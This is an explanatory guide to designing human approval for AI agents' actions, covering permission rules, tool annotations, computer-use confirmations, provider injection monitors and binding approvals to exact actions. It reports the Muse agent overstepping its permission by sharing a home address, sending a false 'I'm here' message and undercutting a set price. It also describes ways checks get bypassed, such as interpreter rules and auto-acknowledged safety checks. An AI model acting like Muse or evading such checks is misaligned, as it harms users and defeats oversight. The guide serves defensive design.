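Claude Code can work more like Codex if the user turns on its sandbox. By default, shell commands inside the sandbox then run without a prompt, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool. An ask rule for a specific command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still causes a prompt. A team that adds the sandbox for extra protection may therefore see fewer approval requests than before.

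The two products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. Claude Code's deny rules always win, but in Codex's newer permission profiles, still in beta, the more specific file rule wins. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of a profile that denies the whole `Documents` folder but makes one folder inside it writable. In Claude Code, the equivalent rules would block access to both folders. Codex ignores a profile if any configuration file it loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, unless an administrator has required profiles.

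The sandbox doesn't cover remote tools such as `cancel_order`. Whether Codex asks for approval before running one depends partly on what the supplier has declared about the tool.

### Tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol gives suppliers a standard way to describe how a tool behaves. A March 2025 revision added four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, which Model Context Protocol (2026) lists with their defaults.

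| Annotation | What it indicates | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

A client that follows the defaults will treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. But all four annotations are only hints. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, warns against basing tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

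The same supplier writes both the label and the tool. A dishonest supplier could mark a tool that deletes orders as read-only, and the client can't inspect the code on the supplier's server to find out. An honest supplier might add a side effect to a lookup tool and forget to change the label. Even an accurate "read-only" label doesn't mean a call is private, since the supplier receives whatever the agent puts in the query.

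A client can still act on an untrusted label when the label calls for more caution. A harmless tool wrongly marked as destructive causes an unnecessary prompt, while a destructive tool wrongly marked as harmless may cause data loss. Codex partly follows this logic by always requiring approval for a tool with a destructive annotation, even if the supplier has also marked it as read-only. Claude Code lets a server mark a tool as needing user interaction, and then asks about each call even if an allow rule covers it.

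For the support agent, the company could reasonably accept annotations from its own order server, whose code it can read and test. For a courier's parcel-tracking server, the company should look at what each tool does and write its own rules.

### Standing grants

People also create rules while they work. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, it offers "Yes" and also "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves the second answer as an allow rule, which applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. But an approval to edit files ends with the session. If one line contains several commands, a single "don't ask again" answer can save up to five rules.

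Claude Code offers such an answer only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. Applications built on the SDK can offer the same choice by returning a suggested rule along with the approval. From then on, matching calls are resolved at step 5 and no longer reach the callback.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It says that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which amount to nearly the same thing. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

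The announcement doesn't state whether the 43% is a share of all active users or only of those who wrote a shell rule. If it is a share of all active users, the two groups together make up 48% of them, so almost everyone who wrote a shell rule (49.5%) had in effect allowed arbitrary code. If it is a share of those who wrote a shell rule, the two groups make up about 24% of active users, which is still large but only about half of those who wrote one.

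According to the same announcement, 62% of users had either used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines users who stopped being asked about `npm test` with users who turned off nearly all prompts. A clearer sign is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing manual prompts with a classifier, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. They also cover only one coding tool, and support staff might behave differently.

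### Why an interpreter rule allows almost anything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with `python`. Claude Code checks the first word, and the Python interpreter then runs whatever code follows. The rule would match whether that code added up a column of figures, deleted a folder or uploaded a customer list.

Such a rule also weakens the others. A deny rule for a folder stops Claude's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the files itself. If the support agent's shell has access to the password for the order system, a Python program could cancel order 123 without calling `cancel_order`, so an ask rule for that tool would not trigger.

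A narrower rule, such as `python daily_report.py`, helps because it allows only one script. But an agent that can edit that script can change what the approved command does. The same is true of `npm test`, which runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its test. For tools that start other commands inside a prepared environment, such as `devbox run`, Anthropic advises including the inner command in the rule.

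To limit what the program does, the company needs controls that apply while the program runs, such as a sandbox. It can also keep the order system's password on the server behind `cancel_order`, where the shell can't access it. Auto mode instead suspends broad interpreter rules so that the commands they cover go to its classifier, but the rules apply again when the user leaves that mode.

### Choosing the rules

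A developer can sort actions by three properties: whether someone can undo them, how many people or systems they affect, and how much harm a mistake would cause. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a similar scale, from 0 for a reversible change in the local workspace to 10 for irreversible damage across a company. For the support agent, the result might look like this.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who or what it affects | Rule |
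|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 123 | Nothing to undo | One customer's record | Allow |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Nobody outside the company | Allow |
| Email the customer | No | One customer | Ask |
| Cancel order 123 | Only while the items are in stock | One customer | Ask |
| Refund $120 | Only if the customer agrees to pay it back | The company's money | Ask |
| Cancel all open orders | Not in practice | Every waiting customer | Deny |

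The last row is a denial because no employee should approve that request from a support chat. Asking would only create a chance that someone approves it by mistake. Asking before every lookup would take up staff time and prevent very little harm.

OpenAI divides network access similarly for its own use of Codex. It allows the destinations it expects, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees then mostly see the cases that the company couldn't decide in advance.

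In Claude Code, deny rules always take precedence, so a developer can't deny the whole order server and then allow lookups as an exception. A better approach is to allow the lookup tool by name and let the mode or the callback handle the rest. Settings files also can't express a condition on an MCP tool's arguments, so "ask above $100" has to go in a hook or the callback. Since `cancel_order` takes only an order number, that code should get the order's value from the order system, not from the model.

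### Testing that consequential tools reach a decision

A test should make real calls against a copy of the order system. Reading the configuration isn't enough, because rules can come from several files and some mistakes produce no error.

1. List the effects that matter, such as cancelling, refunding and emailing. Next to each, write down every tool that can cause it, including tools from MCP servers and the shell.
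2. Have the agent cancel a test order while the callback records each request and rejects it. The callback should receive one request, and the order should stay open. Then approve a second attempt and check that the order system cancels the order once.
3. Use the settings files from the live system. A developer's own machine may have standing grants that hide a missing prompt, or stricter rules that hide a missing denial.
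4. Test each deny and ask rule with a call that it should catch. Claude Code warns at startup about a rule that names an unknown tool, but it skips this check for names that contain an underscore, which every MCP tool name does. If someone writes `mcp__order__cancel_order` for a server called `orders`, the rule blocks nothing and no warning appears.
5. Make the hook fail on purpose. With `onFailure` set to `"block"`, the tool's result should report that the hook failed and that Claude Code blocked the call.
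6. Leave a request unanswered, and run the agent once with no callback at all. In neither case should the order change.
7. Repeat the tests in every permission mode that staff can select, with a subagent making the call, and after each upgrade.

Logs can show afterwards whether a person was involved. Codex can record each tool decision and whether it came from the configuration or the user, but this logging is off by default. If a month of records shows cancellations that only the configuration approved, an allow rule is probably broader than the company intended.

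## How do computer-use systems ask before a click or a keystroke?

A permission rule can refer to `cancel_order` because the function's name shows what it does. An agent that works through a browser may instead cancel an order by opening its page and clicking a button. The harness then receives only a request to click at coordinates such as x=405, y=157. In OpenAI's guide to computer use, a click at those coordinates selects a search box. On an order page, a click at the same coordinates could press the "Cancel order" button.

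Computer use runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns mouse or keyboard actions, and the harness performs them and sends a new screenshot. All left clicks have the same action type, so a rule based only on the type must require approval for every left click or none. Typing is also hard to classify. Google's Gemini documentation page *Computer use* describes a `type` action with an option to press Enter afterwards, so a single request can fill in a form and submit it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a `left_click` action that can omit the coordinates. The click then lands wherever the cursor is, and the harness has to check earlier actions to find the location.

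### Working out what a click will do

If the harness controls the browser through code, it can find the element under the click's coordinates and read its label. This is harder on a desktop where the harness has only an image of the screen.

A confirmation prompt can also include the model's own description of the action. Gemini 3 models attach an `intent` to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." An intent that mentions cancelling order 123 would help a reviewer far more than a pair of coordinates. But the same model chooses the click and writes the intent, so if it has opened order 132 by mistake, the intent will probably still mention order 123.

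A third source is a classifier, a separate model that evaluates the proposed action or checks the screen for suspicious text. The provider usually runs it, so the developer sees the result but has little control over how the classifier produces it.

Developers can make an agent's actions easier to guard by giving it more specific tools. OpenAI's browser toolset lets the model refer to named elements on a page instead of coordinates. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent creates a visitor badge, and the developer's code allows it only to type "Mira" in the name field and click the "Create badge" button. Anthropic recommends its own browser tool over full desktop control for tasks that stay inside web pages. If an order system has an API, a `cancel_order` function is easier to guard than a click.

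### Who asks, and who enforces the answer

In a computer-use system, a confirmation request can come from the model, the provider's API or the developer's application.

| Source | What leads to the question | What holds back the click on "Cancel order" |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in conversation | Its training and instructions | Only the model, which waits for an answer before requesting the click |
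| The provider's API | A safety system that examines the action or the screen | The application, if the developer has written code to act on the warning |
| The developer's application | A rule that the developer wrote | The application, whatever the model or the API reports |

To get confirmation in conversation, the model stops returning actions and writes a question, such as whether to send the email it has just drafted. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described getting stuck at this point. The model's message asked the user to confirm an action, but the API had attached no safety check for the developer to acknowledge. When the developer repeated the request, the task ended.

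In its integration recipes for computer use, OpenAI tells developers to show the user any question the model returns instead of a tool call. The user then has to answer in the conversation. If the employee answers "yes", the model still has to request the click, and it could click on the wrong order, so the application should check that click as it would any other.

### Safety checks from the provider

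OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each add some protection of their own, but they respond to different things.

| Provider | What the provider adds | What it responds to | What the application must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pending safety checks on a set of actions | Risks such as suspected malicious instructions | Hold the actions, and acknowledge the checks to continue |
| Google | A decision to allow an action, require confirmation or block it | Seven categories of risky action | Ask the user, or stop |
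| Anthropic | Classifiers that steer the model | Suspected prompt injection in screenshots and other tool results | Add its own check for consequential actions |

Each of OpenAI's pending checks has an ID, a code and a message. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, another forum question, the code was `malicious_instructions`. To continue, the application returns the check in the `acknowledged_safety_checks` field. If it leaves the check out, the API rejects the request with an error.

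This error can come too late to prevent the action, because the application sends the acknowledgement with the screenshot it takes after clicking in the company's browser. An application that ignores a pending check could therefore cancel order 123 before the API returns the error and stops the conversation with the model. OpenAI's sample stops as soon as it receives a pending check, and OpenAI advises developers to add a human approval callback only when their application can handle such checks.

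Google's safety system classifies each action as allowed, `require_confirmation` or blocked, and the response may include the decision with a short explanation. The policy categories cover financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communication, account creation, changes to data, consent banners and legal agreements. Because the application controls the browser, it has to stop blocked actions itself.

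None of the seven descriptions mentions cancelling an order. The category for financial transactions refers to payments, retail checkout and regulated goods, so it is unclear whether it includes refunds. The company should test whether a click on "Cancel order" reliably produces a request for confirmation, and add its own rule if it doesn't.

Developers can turn off some of Google's policies. In Google's example, an agent archives old logs with the `data_modification` policy disabled. That policy also covers data sharing and deletion, so disabling it just to reduce prompts about moving files removes more protection than necessary.

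Anthropic's classifiers scan what the tools return, including screenshots. When they find a possible prompt injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. An older version of Anthropic's page described the classifiers as steering the model to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. Under the current wording, the model might decide whether the instruction came from the user without asking anyone. Customers can contact support to turn off the protection, for example when no one is available to answer.

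A prompt-injection classifier detects malicious text, so it won't catch an ordinary mistake, such as the support agent confusing two orders on a harmless page. Google's injection detection is separate from its action categories, and developers have to turn it on. It then blocks execution when a screenshot contains hidden instructions.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives early figures for such a classifier. The monitor for Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, missed one of 77 injection attempts by testers trying to defeat the safeguards. It flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. At that rate, an agent that viewed 100 screens per task would pause unnecessarily about once every three tasks.

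After one session revealed new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised the share of attacks it caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The quick repair is useful, but the initial 79% suggests that the monitor does worse on methods OpenAI hasn't yet seen.

### What an acknowledgement proves

OpenAI's API reference page *Input Items* defines the acknowledged checks as those "acknowledged by the developer". The field shows that software returned the check's details, but it doesn't record what a user saw or decided. The software could return those details after an employee studied the screen, after an employee clicked "OK" without reading, or with no employee involved.

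The developer whose program kept failing on the `malicious_instructions` check asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it and continue. A few lines of code that copy every pending check into the acknowledged list would stop the error, but then no person would have a chance to read the warning.

Google's sample code has a similar weakness. A function named `get_safety_confirmation` prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for input. The next lines set `safety_acknowledgement` to true. Google tells developers to ask the end user, so the function is a placeholder, but if a developer copies it unchanged, the code will automatically approve every action that requires confirmation. The page's longer example of carrying out actions doesn't check the safety decision, so the developer has to add that step.

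As with an SDK's `approve` method, the application must identify who answered and record the decision. For a click, the record should also include the warning and what was on the screen. Only the code that receives a "yes" from the employee should set the acknowledgement.

### The application's own check

OpenAI's simplest computer-use example shows how an application can control a click. The model sees a page about a parcel and has to open the section labelled "Show pickup details". Before each action, the SDK calls a function the developer wrote.

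1. If the action is a screenshot, the function allows it.
2. If the action is anything other than a plain left click, the function refuses it.
3. For a left click, the function finds the current position and size of "Show pickup details" on the page.
4. It allows the click only if the coordinates fall inside that area.

The code that performs the click repeats the test because the page may have changed since the first test. The example also blocks the page's network requests, limits the run to six model requests, and checks at the end that the details are open.

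No person is involved in this example, but the same function could ask one for approval. For the support agent, the function could allow clicks on navigation links, refuse clicks on unknown elements and send a click on "Cancel order" to an employee for approval. It should show the employee the order's number and value from the order system, not the coordinates of the click.

The check also has to cover the keyboard. If "Cancel order" has keyboard focus, pressing Enter may do the same as clicking it, so the function should find out which element has focus before it allows the keystroke.

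In OpenAI's booking demo, the agent fills in a fictional reservation, and the application asks the user for approval before submitting it. The program then compares the saved details with the expected ones. The user can watch the browser and take control at any time. Taking control is useful when the screen is too confusing for a simple "yes" or "no".

### OpenAI's three levels of confirmation

OpenAI's recipes also set out which actions need a person. They recommend keeping someone involved in purchases, destructive actions, work in logged-in accounts and anything hard to reverse, and then sort specific actions into three levels. At the strictest level, the user has to take over from the agent for two actions:

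- the final step of changing a password
- getting past a browser's or website's safety barrier, such as an HTTPS warning (which reports an insecure connection) or a paywall

At the second level, the agent has to ask immediately before it acts, even if the user's original request seemed to allow the action:

- deleting local or cloud data
- changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting forms of access such as API keys
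- solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software
- installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts, extensions or code for the browser console
- sending, posting or submitting something, or otherwise representing the user to a third party
- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them
- confirming a financial transaction
- changing system settings such as the VPN, security settings or the computer's password
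- taking an action related to medical care

At the third level, explicit permission in the user's first request can be enough:

- logging in to a site that the user asked to visit
- accepting a browser's permission prompts
- passing an age check
- accepting an "are you sure?" warning from a third party
- uploading files
- moving or renaming files
- entering code that the model wrote into a tool or operating system
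- sending sensitive data, if the user approved that specific use of it

If permission for a third-level action is missing or unclear, the agent should ask right before taking it.

The lists overlap. Changing a computer's password is a second-level action, but the final step of changing any password is a first-level action. Uploading a file can be a third-level action, but an upload to a public website also posts something on the user's behalf. OpenAI doesn't give a rule for such cases. A developer can safely apply the stricter level, though this means asking the user an extra question.

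Suppose an employee tells the support agent to cancel order 123 and refund $120. The refund is a financial transaction, so the agent should still ask just before it goes through. If the order page then shows "Are you sure?", the employee's approval can reasonably cover that warning too. But the developer needs to know which click takes effect. If the first click cancels the order and the second only closes a message, asking before the second click is too late.

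### When to ask, and what counts as permission

OpenAI advises that an agent finish the safe work first and ask immediately before the next risky action, rather than at the start of the task. By then it can show the actual order, amount and recipient. If it asked at the start, the employee might approve "process the refund" before anyone had looked up the amount.

The agent must ask earlier when it handles sensitive data, because OpenAI counts typing the data into a form as sending it. A web page can transmit each character as it is typed, before the user presses "Submit". Visiting an address that contains the data also counts as sending it. Sensitive data includes contact details, medical and financial information, passwords, one-time codes, precise location and browsing history. Before typing any of it, the agent must explain what it will share, with whom and why, unless the user has already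 approved that specific use. It may use only values that the user supplied or authorised, and must not guess.

Google's sample instructions tell the agent to pause later. When asked to send money, the agent enters the recipient's details and the amount, then stops before clicking "Send". That would prevent an unwanted payment, but a hostile page could already have captured the details. Google's instructions are stricter about logins, requiring confirmation before any login, while OpenAI allows the user's first request to count as confirmation.

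Under OpenAI's guidance, text on the screen never counts as permission, however urgent or official it looks. This covers websites, emails, PDFs, chats, tool results and third-party text that the user pastes into a prompt. Words the user writes in the prompt are valid instructions. If a customer's email to the support agent contains "Your manager has approved a $500 refund", the agent should treat that as the customer's claim. The manager's approval has to come through the company's own approval screen. When text looks like phishing or prompt injection, the agent should stop and ask the user how to proceed.

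OpenAI provides some of these rules as text that developers can add to the agent's instructions, but it tells developers to enforce permissions in the application and execution environment as well.

### What "always allow" covered in the Muse incident

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about the arrangement.

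*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, says that Robb chose "always allow" when he first gave the agent, Muse, access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He later learned that this permission had led Muse to disclose the address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing it or accepting an offer.

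Meta had described a system that could have worked more as he expected. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported at the launch that users could limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Muse would require approval for more sensitive actions and carry on with lower-risk tasks that the user had already authorised. Meta's executives wanted to avoid asking so often that people approved requests by reflex. That is reasonable, but an agent should still ask before agreeing to a stranger's visit to someone's home, even if the user has allowed routine replies.

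Under OpenAI's guidance, Robb's standing permission would not have been enough. The agent would have had to ask before sending messages to a buyer, because they represent the user to a third party. It would also have needed approval for the specific use of an address, which is sensitive data. But asking about every message would make a sales agent tedious to use. A practical design could let the agent answer questions about the keyboard without asking, then seek Robb's approval when it has a price, a buyer and a proposed time.

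The false message about being at home is a separate problem from Muse's permission to send messages. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse later wrote that it should stop its automatic replies from claiming that Robb was home when it couldn't verify this. Robb told it not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and it apologised. But Muse had also appeared to break another of his instructions by offering a price $100 below the minimum he had set for a different item, an error that Meta acknowledged. Changing the "always allow" permission would have been more dependable than giving Muse another instruction, and Robb went further by disconnecting it from most of his apps.

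### Several actions in one batch

A model can return several actions at once to save time. To cancel order 123, it might request a click on "Cancel order", a click on "Yes, cancel" and a screenshot. If the harness asks for approval once for the whole batch, or checks only the first action, it may complete the cancellation before anyone has considered the second click.

OpenAI tells developers to stop a batch of actions before the first one that needs confirmation. Anthropic advises checking before each action, because a batch can complete a multi-step task in one turn. The harness also can't reliably classify a whole batch in advance, because the second click may land on a dialogue box that appears only after the first. It therefore has to check the page again between clicks.

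One approval can still cover several actions if the user can see what they are. OpenAI suggests combining risky actions that are well defined and about to happen, but leaving out later steps that are unclear. An employee could approve the cancellation and the $120 refund together, but the request shouldn't also include "and resolve any other problems with this customer".

After a refusal, the application has to tell the model which actions it carried out. Anthropic requires a result for every action in a batch. If one fails, the application reports the error and marks each later action as not executed. The application can report a rejected click the same way. Otherwise, if the click was meant to cancel an order, the model might proceed as if the order were cancelled and write to the customer. Developers can avoid batches by setting Anthropic's API to return at most one action per turn, but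 each action then requires another exchange with the model.

### Scripts that click

For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends that the model write a program to control the browser or desktop and that the application run it. A single program can contain loops, conditions and dozens of clicks, but the harness receives it as one tool call.

OpenAI's sample application prints the code and asks the user to type "yes" before running it. OpenAI describes this as a conservative demonstration and says a production system must enforce rules for specific actions. It also warns that removing the confirmation prompt doesn't put those rules in place.

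Reading the code isn't always enough to predict its effects. Suppose a script cancels every order marked "delayed" on a page. An employee who expects one such order might approve it, but the page could list 40 by the time the script runs. A script that clicks at fixed coordinates is even harder to judge, because coordinates don't show what will be clicked, whether they appear in code or in a separate action.

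The runtime, the environment that executes the script, therefore has to enforce the limits. The company could give scripts a `cancel_order` helper that pauses for approval on every call. If a script looped over 40 orders, the employee would see the first request and could stop the rest. The helper works as a limit only if the script has no other way to cancel an order. OpenAI's JavaScript setup gives scripts full control of the browser, so a script could click the page's own cancel button instead. To prevent this, the company would have to offer a narrower set of functions or make the order system reject unapproved cancellations.

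OpenAI recommends running generated code in a disposable container or virtual machine with few privileges, separate from the program that holds the API credentials. It notes that two common ways to confine code, Node.js's `vm` module and a restricted set of Python variables, are not security boundaries.

The application in OpenAI's sample stops waiting for a result after 30 seconds, but the script may keep running. The runtime therefore needs its own time limit, and the application should look up the orders before it retries, as it would after a crash.

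### How often models ask when they should

OpenAI first measured how often its Operator agent made mistakes without safeguards. It ran 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email, and found 13 errors. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

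OpenAI then trained the model to ask before actions with outside effects and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but the card doesn't give a count of the errors that remained. The estimate also depends on users catching mistakes when the model asks, since an email will still go to the wrong person if the user approves it without noticing the address.

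Operator also had a "watch mode" that didn't depend on the model stopping for confirmation. On sensitive sites such as email services, it paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It didn't require the user to approve each action, so a user who was looking at the page could still miss a wrong click.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with a version based on o3. According to OpenAI (2025), this version had extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published that July, reports that the o3 version asked only slightly more often than the older one, in 92.1% of relevant cases compared with 90.8%. ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with other tools, scored 91.0%. OpenAI considers that figure too low because the test counted many correct confirmations as failures. On critical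 actions, ChatGPT agent scored 100.0% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes communication.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives more recent results for confirmations during computer use. A score of 1.00 is perfect.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
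| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The models request confirmation most reliably for actions involving money and important messages, where failing to do so would usually do the most harm. The general score has barely changed since GPT-5.2. The card doesn't include the number of test cases, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. It also omits how often the models request confirmation unnecessarily, which adds to approval fatigue.

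These scores apply to models with OpenAI's confirmation policy in their system message. Developers who use the API can adapt the policy, and OpenAI can update it quickly when it finds a problem. A company that rewrites the policy for its support agent can't assume the published scores still apply, and should run its own tests.

OpenAI reports in its safety overview that, in tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. It was also significantly more resistant to prompt injection. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for the user to catch at a confirmation step, but these results don't measure how often the model asks for confirmation.

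Even a model with a high score can take a fair number of actions without requesting confirmation. If 0.98 means that GPT-5.6 Sol requested confirmation in 98% of the financial cases, and the support agent performed as it did in the test, a company that issued 500 refunds a week through a browser could expect about ten to go out without a confirmation request from the model. A check in the application could send those ten to an employee as well, provided it recognised the click that issues the refund.

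## Is the action that runs the action that was approved?

Under European payment rules, the code a customer enters to approve an online payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same standard to AI agents, so an approval should cover exactly the action that runs. The binding is the link between approval and action that ensures this. For the support agent, it should prevent an approval to cancel order 123 from cancelling order 132. It should also stop the cancellation if order 123 has changed since the reviewer saw it.

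### What an approval record should contain

Software binds an approval to an action by storing a record of the approval and comparing the pending call with that record just before execution. Comparing each field rules out a different error.

| Field | Value for order 123 | What goes unchecked without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | The supervisor's login | Whether that person may approve cancellations |
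| Agent and session | The support agent, in this customer's conversation | Use of the approval by another agent or in a later conversation |
| Tool | `cancel_order`, with its version | Use of another tool, or of a changed one |
| Exact arguments | Order number 123 | Cancellation of a different order |
| State of the target | Version 7 of the order, with a $40 refund due | Changes to the order since the approval |
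| Expiry | 15 minutes after the approval | Use of the approval days or weeks later |

A tool's name is weak evidence of what the tool does. *ToolContractGate* (2026) gives the example of a tool that keeps its name, input format and read-only label while the server behind it starts writing records, so a check of those three things would still pass. The company can give its own `cancel_order` a new version number whenever the code changes, but it has to rely on outside suppliers to do the same for their tools.

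Software often stores the arguments as a digest, a short string calculated from the data that changes whenever the data does. The software has to write the arguments in a standard form first, or the same call can produce two digests. Kodathala and colleagues found that in Microsoft's design for agent approvals, three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in a checking program written in another language. That mismatch would block a valid action, which is inconvenient but safer than allowing a wrong one. If the reviewer edits the arguments, the software has to calculate the digest from the edited version.

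Lecture slides from UT Austin show a fuller record for an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The record lists the course, the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions. The digest would reveal a change to the questions even if the quiz kept the same number. The record also includes the preconditions that no student has attempted the quiz and that it is unpublished.

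*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also requires a record of where the authority for each field came from. Under such a rule, the agent could quote a bank account number from a customer's email in its reply, but the email alone wouldn't authorise a refund to that account.

The record also has to show whether the approval has already been used. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, only the run's saved state held this information, so restoring an older copy made a used approval valid again. A one-time number that the order system stores and checks itself would prevent a second use.

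The same audit tested eight mechanisms for binding. Three passed, one passed in part, and four failed, as their arguments could change between approval and execution. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed because it ties each call ID to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if they differ. Google's ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations in the test, but it depends on nobody altering its stored sessions. LangGraph failed because it runs whatever arguments the saved thread contains when it resumes. These results describe the frameworks' own approval features, and a developer can close much of the gap by comparing digests inside the tool and resuming runs only from a trusted service.

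### Order 123 changes after the approval

Suppose order 123 contains one lamp that cost $40. At 10:00 the supervisor approves its cancellation with a $40 refund. At 10:05 the customer, who doesn't know about the request, adds a $160 chair to the order. At 10:10 the harness runs `cancel_order` with the number 123. The arguments match the approved ones, but the call now cancels two items and refunds $200.

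Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. Three checks can help.

1. **A digest of the arguments.** The harness calculates the digest again before the call and compares it with the one in the approval. This catches a call that now names order 132. It doesn't catch the chair, because the order number is the same.
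2. **A version number on the order.** The order system raises the number with every change. The supervisor approved version 7, and adding the chair created version 8, so the order system refuses the cancellation.
3. **A final check of the effect.** Just before execution, the order system works out what the cancellation would do now and compares it with the approved effect, one lamp and $40. This also catches changes outside the order record, such as a new restocking fee.

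| Change after the approval | Digest of the arguments | Version number | Final check of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call names order 132 | Catches it | Catches it only if the version numbers differ | Catches it only if the items or refund differ |
| The customer adds a chair | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The company adds a restocking fee | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
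| The customer corrects a phone number | Allows the call | Refuses the call unnecessarily | Allows the call |
| The customer phones to keep the order | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

For the last change, either a person must withdraw the approval, or the order needs a note that the system treats as a new version. When a check blocks a call, the harness should send the supervisor a new request that shows the current refund.

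The check and the cancellation also have to happen as one operation. If the harness reads version number 7 and then sends the cancellation separately, the customer can still add the chair between the two steps. The harness should send "cancel order 123 if it is still at version 7", and the order system should test the condition and cancel the order in a single transaction.

In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure with a real approval system for coding agents. One session requested approval to write to a file, and a second session changed the file before that write ran. The system checked the user, the file path, the type of operation and the permission, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content. This happened in the only live run that reached the relevant conditions.

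Zhang and colleagues then tested a version check on 300 constructed cases. It blocked all 160 writes that would have overwritten newer content and allowed all 140 valid ones. This is unsurprising, because the cases differed in the number that the check compares. The test also doesn't show how often approvals go out of date in practice. They also explain that a time limit can't replace the version check, because a short limit expires while a careful reviewer is still reading and a long one leaves time for the target to change. In the order example, a 15-minute expiry would have allowed the $200 refund.

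*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls the problem "stale consent" and tests a tool named EffectGuard that works like the third check. EffectGuard does a trial run of the action, asks the user to approve the result, and checks immediately before execution that the real effect is no broader. The researchers collected 1,377 valid proposals from agents in four simulated settings. When the approval covered only the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of proposals had a broader effect than the user had approved. EffectGuard let none of these through and blocked no harmless ones. Locking each approval to a snapshot of the data also prevented every broader effect, but it blocked some harmless actions, just as a version number check would if someone had corrected a phone number after the approval.

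The problem arose much more often when tools accepted references whose target could change, instead of specific targets. A tool that cancels "the customer's latest order" might cancel order 124 if that order was placed after the approval. `cancel_order` avoids this particular error by taking an order number.

### Checking a click when it happens

Web pages change while an agent is working. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example from the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area an agent was about to click. In one of the paper's tests, a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy it, so the purchase would break the user's $600 limit even though the buy button hasn't moved. All ten browser agents in the study failed on at least one type of page change. They usually took seconds to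 plan a click, and waiting for a person's approval can add minutes.

OpenAI's parcel example guards against such changes with its second test, which checks at the moment of the click that the coordinates still fall on "Show pickup details". That test would still pass if an advertisement covered the control without moving it, so the function should also check which element is on top at those coordinates. The test also doesn't verify what clicking the button will do. On an order page, the function should therefore confirm that the page still belongs to order 123, and the order system should still check the version and the refund.

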